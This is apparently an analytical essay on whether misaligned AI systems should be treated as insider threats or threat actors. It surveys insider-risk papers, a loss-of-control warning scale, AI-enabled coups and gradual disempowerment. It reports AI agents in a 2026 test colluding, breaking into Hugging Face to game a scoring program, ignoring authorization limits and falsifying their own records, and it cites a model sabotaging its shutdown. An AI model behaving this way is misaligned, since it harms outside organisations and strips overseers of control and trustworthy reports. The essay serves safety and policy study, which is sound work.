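In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made the fullest attempt to treat the AI system itself as a threat actor. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) starts from the US government's definition of an insider threat as the danger that someone with authorized access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security. The paper reduces this to two conditions, that the insider has authorized access to something important and that he takes actions that can damage national security, on purpose or not.

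AI models increasingly meet the first condition. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its platform GenAI.mil has had more than 1.3 million users. For the second condition, Pistillo and colleagues match behaviour that researchers have seen in models, mostly in experiments, to the categories in government manuals:

| Behaviour of the model | What it could count as |
|---|---|
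| Secretly reporting information to outsiders | A leak, meaning a deliberate disclosure |
| Blackmailing its developers or users | A leak |
| Sabotaging a task or a system | Virtual sabotage, or a cyber threat, intentional or not |
| Copying its weights to another computer | Unauthorized disclosure, a cyber threat or theft of government property |
| Mishandling secrets by mistake | A spill, meaning an accidental disclosure |

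Some of these matches are loose. Blackmail is a threat to disclose something, so it becomes a leak only if the model carries out the threat. But most of them work, and they lead to the memo's main claim, that the risk from a misaligned model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. This seems right about the damage. One of the memo's human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco control over parts of its own network, and the city would have lost the same control if a program had done it.

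The definition is also easier to apply to a model than Singer's formula of capability times intent. Careless employees count as insider risks, so an official can call a model an insider risk without first deciding whether it has intentions.

In practice the rules leave models out because most refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so an office that monitors cleared staff may have no duty to monitor the software those staff use. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under conditions like those in which it will be used, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the tests and the monitoring failed. They also want written grounds for taking away a model's access. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in an experiment designed to provoke it doesn't show that a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

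### Where the comparison strains

An AI system and a malicious employee may require different remedies even if they cause the same harm. Security offices expect people to change slowly. INSA's *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a white paper from an American intelligence association, assumes that a loyal employee "does not suddenly transform" into a malicious one. Gradual change gives colleagues time to notice a grudge or a money problem. A model can behave differently from one task to the next, or after an overnight update, and it has no private life that could show warning signs.

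Vetting is also different, though here the model has one advantage for the vetter. Investigators can't interview its old neighbours, but they can put it in the same situation 10,000 times, which they can't do with an applicant. If it never misbehaves, the highest rate of misconduct p that is still reasonably compatible with the result comes from

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. That would be excellent evidence about a person who makes a few important decisions a year. A department that gave the model a million tasks could still see 300 cases of misconduct, and more if the model had recognized the tests and behaved better in them.

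Agencies deter human insiders partly with the threat of dismissal and prison. Revoking a model's access protects the agency from further harm, but nobody knows whether the threat of losing access would change the model's behavior beforehand.

The hardest problem is that an agency may use many copies of one model. Security rules often require two people to approve a dangerous step. Suppose that each of two employees has a 1 per cent chance of approving something he shouldn't. If they decide independently, both will approve it 0.01 per cent of the time. Now replace them with two copies of a model, and suppose that when one copy approves, the other does so nine times out of ten:

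0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

The chance is now 0.9 per cent, ninety times as high, although the rule hasn't changed. A second copy is a much weaker safeguard than a second person, unless the agency uses a different model or gives the two copies very different information.

The SL5 Task Force, which is trying to make RAND's highest security level achievable, also classifies misaligned models as insiders. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the task force, which wants American laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In the first revision of its standard, the task force says that misaligned or compromised models might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out, and calls them "a distinct form of insider threat".

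"Distinct" seems the right word, because some of the standard's measures for human insiders, such as periodic criminal checks, don't make sense for a model. Others do, such as account audits, and the programme extends to intensive monitoring of the most sensitive work. The standard also aims to protect the integrity of models and research, which RAND had mostly excluded in 2024, so its scope would include a model that secretly sabotaged an experiment without stealing anything. The task force thinks that, without a special effort, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research, and by then such sabotage could matter a great deal.

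### Warning signs without an enemy

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, borrowed from military intelligence instead. Since the early Cold War, analysts have kept lists of signs that might precede an attack. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) quote the US military's definition of an indicator as information about "the intention or capability of an adversary". Their own definition leaves out the adversary and covers any behaviour by an AI system that could signal progress towards loss of control.

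Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that only resembled the intended one in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Several of these names imply a motive that the evidence doesn't establish. Under self-preservation, they cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. The models in this research disabled the mechanism and carried on with their assigned task, so they may have been trying to finish it, with no concern for their survival.

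IST then sorts the evidence into warning levels, in the manner of a national terrorism alert:

| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real deployments, or two indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
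| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the move from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. In February 2026, IST declined to say which level the world had reached. Five months later, a case arose to which the scale could be applied.

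### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. Most of the public evidence comes from two reports of 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by two METR researchers working with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and offline. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in the attack.

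OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to agents running an unreleased research model, and a smaller part to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

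The agents were trying to pass the test anyway, by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked and less to steal answers, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. Many agents already had the answers but thought the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

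The agents' written reasoning, which METR examined, suggests that they knew they were hacking, although Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the AI did not know this and was just completing a task. Agents noted that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined quickly, which is roughly what one would expect from the calculation about two copies. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no authorization to touch an outside company, then continued when another agent wrote "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

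These conclusions have limits. METR had six days to review about 1,300 long transcripts, so it left much of the reading to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the report. METR could not question the main model. The agents under investigation had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

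The incident could be rated level 3 or level 4 on IST's scale. The agents caused measurable harm and worked on concealment, both of which belong to level 4. But OpenAI stopped the test runs and Hugging Face shut the agents out, so the incident stays at level 3 by Verma's test of reversibility.

### The attackers on RAND's scale

RAND wrote its operational capacity tiers for thefts of model weights, but nothing in their five entries depends on what the attacker is after. For the July attack they come out as follows:

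| Entry | What the agents had | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|
| People | No people; about 700 agents | Between OC4 (100) and OC5 (1,000) |
| Time | About two and a half days | OC1 |
| Budget | No money of their own | None |
| Infrastructure | OpenAI's research computers, and outside machines they had broken into | OC3 or higher |
| Access | None at Hugging Face, some at OpenAI | Depends on the target |

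An operation that is both OC1 and nearly OC5 has not been classified. One could try to combine the first two entries into an amount of work. If all 700 agents had worked around the clock, they would have put in

700 × 60 hours = 42,000 hours

or about 21 years of full-time work by one person. RAND's OC3 gang of ten would put in five such years if it worked for six months, and an OC4 operation would put in 100, so the attack would fall between them. But this is an upper limit, because many agents joined late or stopped early, and an hour of an agent's work isn't the same as an hour of a person's.

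In RAND's scale, the number of people indicates an attacker's capability because skilled people are scarce. A government that can assign a thousand specialists to one target must be rich and well organized, whereas running seven hundred agents shows only that somebody had enough computers. Most of the agents also ran the same model, while an OC4 team brings together several professions. Still, having many agents helped. Although they got in each other's way, METR found that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

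RAND assumes that longer operations are more serious, because salaries add up and spies need years to get into position. This assumption also fails for AI agents, which can do in a weekend what would take a human team months, so a short attack doesn't indicate an amateur attacker.

The budget entry does not work at all here. Nobody has published what the agents' computing cost, but even an exact figure would be misleading, because RAND uses money partly as a measure of how badly an attacker wants the target. OpenAI was paying for a test and presumably would not have paid anything for this attack.

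Infrastructure is easier to fill in, although all of it belonged to others, and much of it to an owner that was also a victim. In the week after the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. The last entry therefore needs two answers, because the agents were outsiders with no access at Hugging Face but insiders at OpenAI, where they had started with the limited access that their tests required. RAND's OC3 covers outside gangs and lone insiders as alternatives, whereas the July agents were both outsiders and insiders.

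The agents' accomplishments are a better guide to their tier. They found and used previously unknown software flaws, and in RAND's scoring, OC3 is the first tier at which an attacker is more likely than not to do this. One success can't establish the agents' tier, but it suggests replacing the first three entries with the model's capability, the number of copies running at once, and the computing power they get.

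### What intent and "non-state" add

With human attackers, "intent" usually covers purpose, knowledge and malice together. In July, the agents had a purpose, which was to pass the test, and a kind of knowledge, since they wrote that they were exceeding their task. But nothing in either report suggests that they wished Hugging Face any harm.

Knowing the agents' purpose helps an analyst anticipate what they will do. Agents looking for information about a scoring program would probably stop targeting a company that had none, and activity did fall when the break-in produced nothing relevant, though many of the runs also ended at about that time. Whether the agents noticed they were crossing a boundary matters to the developer, because a model that doesn't notice a boundary needs to learn where it is, but more explanation won't fix a model that notices the boundary and crosses it anyway.

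Classing the agents as state or non-state is much less informative. They were non-state because no government ran them. In RAND's scheme, that label implies that an attacker lacks legal cover and a state's resources, and so is probably weaker. But these agents were using the computers of one of the richest companies in the world without its permission. An official would learn more by asking who was running the agents and who could switch them off, which Hugging Face didn't know for several days.

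### Crime, accident or something new

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had identified the source. After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

American authorities then looked for laws that applied. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law. California filed a civil suit accusing OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an unsafe environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the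 Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's summary of an NBC report. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, of which it had made 27 public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, describes another suit, which alleges that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says this suit has no merit.

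These cases treat the attack as something a company negligently allowed, and the public record gives them some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and OpenAI says a team had noticed some of the activity in late May. It is less clear whether American computer crime law applies. Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) found lawmakers and lawyers divided in October over whether to use the existing Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, use the Federal Trade Commission's rules or pass new laws.

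Australia went furthest towards treating such an incident as something new. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website. This was possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. It discovered the incident in August and reported it on 10 September by email to a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive and set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was still adequate, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported.

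His deputy called the breach "relatively minor" in its effects, but it raised a significant legal difficulty. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, explained that offences such as unauthorized access require intention or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality, so in law it can have neither. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or someone in it had the intention or knowledge, which is very hard when nobody ordered or foresaw what the agent did.

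Australia's proposed solution does not depend on the agent's state of mind. Edison reports in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that Albanese has accepted a recommendation to make companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm and it had not taken reasonable precautions. A new regulator could impose large fines, and the government expects to introduce a bill in 2027. Its drafters still have to decide how much a company must have known.

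In all these proceedings, officials accuse the company that developed the AI agent rather than the agent itself. Investigators examine the break-in much as they would any other, and Australia's signals intelligence agency did the forensic work on the Medicare site.

### Whether to keep the actor frame

The best argument for treating an AI system as a threat actor is that a defender often can't tell the two apart. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. It had to find the intruder, cut off access and replace stolen credentials, as it would have against a criminal gang. A security team that asks what an intelligent opponent could do from inside its network will find weaknesses it would miss if it thought of AI only as a product that sometimes fails. Agencies also already have staff and money for countering insider threats, and extending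 a programme is quicker than creating one.

The threat-actor frame is much less useful for explaining why an attack happened. OpenAI later found that, on the same kind of test, its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A defender has no such way to reduce a hostile intelligence service's wish to attack. In this respect the July attack was more like an industrial accident, and its causes included impossible tasks, missing safeguards and unheeded warnings.

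METR had already proposed investigating such incidents for their root causes. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. Investigators who treat the AI as a culprit with a motive may not look that far. Talk of rogue agents can also be convenient for the company that built them. Dana McKay, a computing scholar at RMIT in Melbourne, told Information Age that calling the models misaligned was "a bit disingenuous", since their makers had built them to overcome obstacles.

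It seems best to keep capability in the threat-actor frame but replace intent with propensity, meaning how often a model takes a forbidden action under stated conditions. Instead of guessing at intent, testers can measure propensity, at least when the model doesn't recognize the test, and a developer can try to lower it. But the hundredfold difference also means that a rate measured under one set of conditions may be badly wrong under another. An agency that wants to know how a model will behave on the agency's own network, with its own files and instructions, will have to test it there.

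## Safety concerns that have no outside attacker

The first step in a threat assessment is to name an adversary. Some of the safety community's worries have no adversary, and in others it would be the company that built the model or the government that asked for the assessment.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the first kind of worry in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), four years before RAND began its frontier AI work. They observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories, they thought, drew attention to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives.

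Their main example is the European railway system of 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilize their armies either quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war that most governments entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but in this account the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

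Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for a structural risk by asking whether the danger would stay about the same if one person or organization behaved differently. Suppose that a financial crisis will follow if at least ten of twenty banks hand their trading to similar AI systems, and that competition gives each bank a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If the banks decide independently, a crisis is almost certain. Persuading one bank to abstain would barely change that, so it would not help a regulator to look for the most dangerous bank. If a rule for the whole industry cuts each bank's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of a crisis falls to about 5 per cent.

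Structural pressure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

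An actor-based analysis works easily for misuse. It can also work for some accidents, since insider-threat rules already cover employees who do harm unwittingly, and it works rather well for structural risks between governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could help one state find another's missiles and submarines, which would tempt the threatened state to escalate first in a crisis. Defence analysts have studied this kind of instability since the early Cold War, and RAND's game theory study of the race to AGI is a structural analysis with two named players. The method works much less well when structural pressure acts on thousands of firms, offices and voters who are not anybody's opponents.

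The boundaries between the categories are also disputed. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as overlapping with accidents and misuse. The AI researcher David Krueger objects in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that negligence fits neither of the older categories, accident and misuse, because a negligent company doesn't intend the harm but isn't merely unlucky either. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault.

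Shah's point is a good reason to use the word carefully. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they chose to switch off the brake. A company whose agents break into someone else's computers could likewise blame the race with its competitors, and a court should not have to accept that excuse. A structural explanation is most useful for finding out how to prevent the next accident, and it can be correct even if somebody also deserves to be punished.

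### Losing influence without an attack

The most developed structural argument in the safety community is that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system does what its owner asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions can't function without human work. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to look after people.

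Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn wages. If AI takes over their work, that income goes elsewhere, along with the power to decide what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the laws. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep some of his people content. Kulveit and colleagues cite a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and tend to be less responsive to citizens they don't need to tax.

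An invented budget shows how this could happen. Suppose that taxes on wages provide 60 of a government's 100 units of revenue, and that citizens would respond to a crackdown by withholding a quarter of those taxes. The government would lose 15 per cent of its revenue. Years later, taxes on AI profits have raised its revenue to 300 units, of which wages provide only 15. The same protest would now cost it

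(15 × 0.25) / 300 = 1.25%

Nobody has taken away the citizens' right to protest, but their protest matters much less.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if voters notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, they can end up moving it elsewhere. Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, for example, would repair some of the economic damage but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to change laws and public opinion. Any firm or ministry that insists on human oversight risks losing to competitors that don't.

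Gradual loss of control gives a threat analyst little to work with, because there is no attack chain to break. Most of the steps are legal, and many are improvements when considered separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this risk as unintentional and "multi-agent". Much of the remedy it describes comes after the technology has spread, and involves managing its use and making sure that people's needs are met. The warning signs are also ones that a statistics office could collect more easily than an intelligence service. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

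Defence planning could make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over so much to AI partly because states compete, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence or economy may fall behind one that doesn't. Mitre's list of five national security problems includes the danger that a rival will adopt AGI more successfully. The natural response is to adopt it faster, which deals with the rival but speeds up the process Kulveit and colleagues fear. Some people at RAND have seen this difficulty, since Predd and colleagues made meaningful human agency one of the two aims of their AGI strategy.

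The case for gradual disempowerment still rests mostly on reasoning and analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while AI systems still needed a lot of human help, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive, because Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needed people to run its oil industry, army and courts, whereas AI might replace them in all three.

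Labour's share of GDP held steady through the arrival of electricity, the assembly line and the computer, so a sceptic can reasonably expect it to do the same with AI. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to harder ones, while AI may compete in nearly all mental work. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result. That figure is his personal judgment and isn't based on data.

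### When the dangerous actor is at home

An AI-enabled coup has a human actor with a motive and a plan, so it fits threat analysis much better. In April 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. The difficulty for threat analysis is that the people best placed to do so would be the leaders of a frontier AI company, a head of state or senior military officers.

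Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can carry out a coup alone. Someone has to command the troops, run the ministries and keep the lights on, and any of these people can refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 99 per cent chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If AI systems can do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The earlier figure for a larger plot is too low, because real soldiers watch what the others do and so don't decide independently. Still, needing fewer people makes a plot easier to carry out and to hide.

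Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model before other institutions start to rely on it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

RAND's security levels offer little protection against any of these risks. A company can keep every foreign spy away from its model weights while its chief executive uses the model as he likes. RAND's 2024 study of weights also mostly excluded tampering with a model's behaviour, so it would not cover a secret loyalty. Strong security might even help a plotter by ensuring that nobody else has a comparable system, although it would also make it harder for an outsider to plant a secret loyalty. Anthropic's advice that companies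 guard against their own chief executives is closer to Forethought's concern.

RAND touches on the danger from a company's own government in the last point of its chapter on attack vectors, though most of its analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights secretly. RAND warns that companies will find it "significantly harder" to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations "on their own soil". It doesn't name these countries or add a tier for them.

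The omission matters because a company's own government has options that a foreign one lacks. It can demand the weights under a law, threaten to withdraw a licence or send the police. RAND gives a military takeover a low score even for the strongest attackers, but a domestic government wouldn't need one to get the weights. RAND also expects that a company would need help from national security agencies to reach SL5. That is sensible if the danger comes from abroad, but it gives one of the institutions that Forethought worries about a role in guarding the model.

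Domestic misuse and misalignment may also be hard to separate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover, and he can't easily use people to supervise it, because they might stop him. A threat analyst who labelled this as misuse by a general would be right at first, but possibly wrong a week later if the AI had taken power from him.

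RAND works for the American government, so it is understandable that it has written more about Chinese spies than about an American coup. Government clients, like philanthropic donors, can influence which questions RAND studies. Defence analysts have the methods to study a domestic plotter, since officials have studied coups in other countries for decades, but it is much more awkward to give the results to a minister who is one of the possible plotters.

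### Secrecy, rivalry and closed models

Some critics think the security framing is harmful. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race between nations could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Their concern applies to any threat assessment that puts a rival state at the top of its scale. Readers who learn that only the most capable states can mount an OC5 operation will probably think of China, and may then be less willing to support sharing safety research with Chinese laboratories.

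Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had also doubted the biological threat, objected to the preference for closed models. In October 2023 both signed an open letter, published by Mozilla, that called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. LeCun had an interest in the outcome because he worked for Meta, which was giving away its model weights, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

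The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society dependent on a few systems whose failure could affect everyone. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

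These critics are right that security measures reduce openness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe compartmentalization that bars most of a laboratory's own staff from seeing certain work, so outside researchers can't check it either. But RAND leaves others to decide which models need protecting, so its scales don't imply that every model should be closed. The criticism applies more strongly to companies and officials who treat secrecy as proof of responsibility.

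A defender of RAND can also reply that officials act on threats they can identify. In its weights report, RAND says that companies and policymakers need tiers of attackers to match security to a model's capabilities. It had seen that when flexible standards let each organization set its own requirements, organizations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. That is tolerable when a company is risking only its own money, but not when a theft would endanger everyone else. Naming attackers also helps outsiders hold a company to account, as Anthropic's critics did when the company removed some insiders from its list of attackers.

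RAND's crisis exercises partly support the reply. According to Jackson, players were often delayed because they didn't know who was responsible. If officials wait to identify an attacker before they act, a briefing that describes a threat actor will get their attention. But they will be slow to respond to an accident that looks like an attack, and they may never respond to a gradual change that nobody is directing.

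### RAND without an adversary

RAND has also written about AI risk without starting from an attacker, as in Brian Jackson's July 2026 paper on resilience. Jackson takes his main idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow meant systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are also tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can understand or isolate it. An extra alarm may not help, because it adds another part that can fail.

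Jackson thinks AI agents will make both properties worse, because companies are connecting unpredictable, very fast software to systems that were already complicated. He therefore expects "normal AI accidents". He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. For scale, he recalls the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, which involved no attacker and cost an estimated $13 billion worldwide.

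Jackson sets aside both human extinction and limitless abundance, and describes four futures between them. AI brings large benefits in each, but the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption ranges from small in the first to nearly catastrophic in the last. The benefits exceed the harm only in the first two. He argues that a country should aim for the largest net benefit over time, which may not go to the country that develops advanced AI first.

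Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's. With invented numbers, suppose that AI brings each country 100 units of benefit a year and costs the winner 90. The winner gains 10 units a year. The runner-up, which pays only 85.5, gains 14.5 but starts three years later. It catches up after t years, when

10t = 14.5(t − 3), so t ≈ 9.7

If the winner's costs are 102, it loses 2 units a year, while the runner-up, with costs of 96.9, gains 3.1. The result depends on benefits and costs being close together and staying constant, as Jackson assumes for simplicity. If the costs were 10, the same 5 per cent advantage would add just half a unit a year, and the runner-up would need more than 500 years to catch up.

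To reduce the harm, Jackson wants barriers at every level of society that stop a failure from spreading. People could keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach. Companies could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't become thousands of purchases. Power companies could stay able to run without AI, and data centre operators could learn to shut down one misbehaving system without cutting off all their customers. Local emergency managers would find out in advance whether they have the legal authority to disconnect a data centre. Jackson also suggests a public reporting line for AI misbehaviour, modelled on the "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism.

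Like other kinds of hardening, most of these measures work even if nobody knows who caused the incident. They also cover harms that a threat-actor analysis would miss, such as when a well-meaning company's badly designed agent disrupts its suppliers. Jackson uses the term "security externality", taken from research on terrorism after 2001, for a risk that one firm's choices impose on others. He notes that firms may underinvest in protection because another firm's carelessness can still bring them down, which is a structural problem in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. He proposes that firms work together or that governments take the lead.

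Jackson's defences include programmes for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which are rare in such lists. He recommends them mainly because unemployment could lead to unrest and violence, and a country that avoids these will do better than its competitors. His argument therefore still involves rival countries, though it no longer involves an attacker. He also says that he ignores how benefits and burdens are divided within a country, so a future in which a few people receive the benefits and everyone else bears the burdens could still count as good.

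Gradual disempowerment would therefore be hard to see in Jackson's accounts. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve, while people have less and less influence over any of it. Jackson's method would record a large net benefit.
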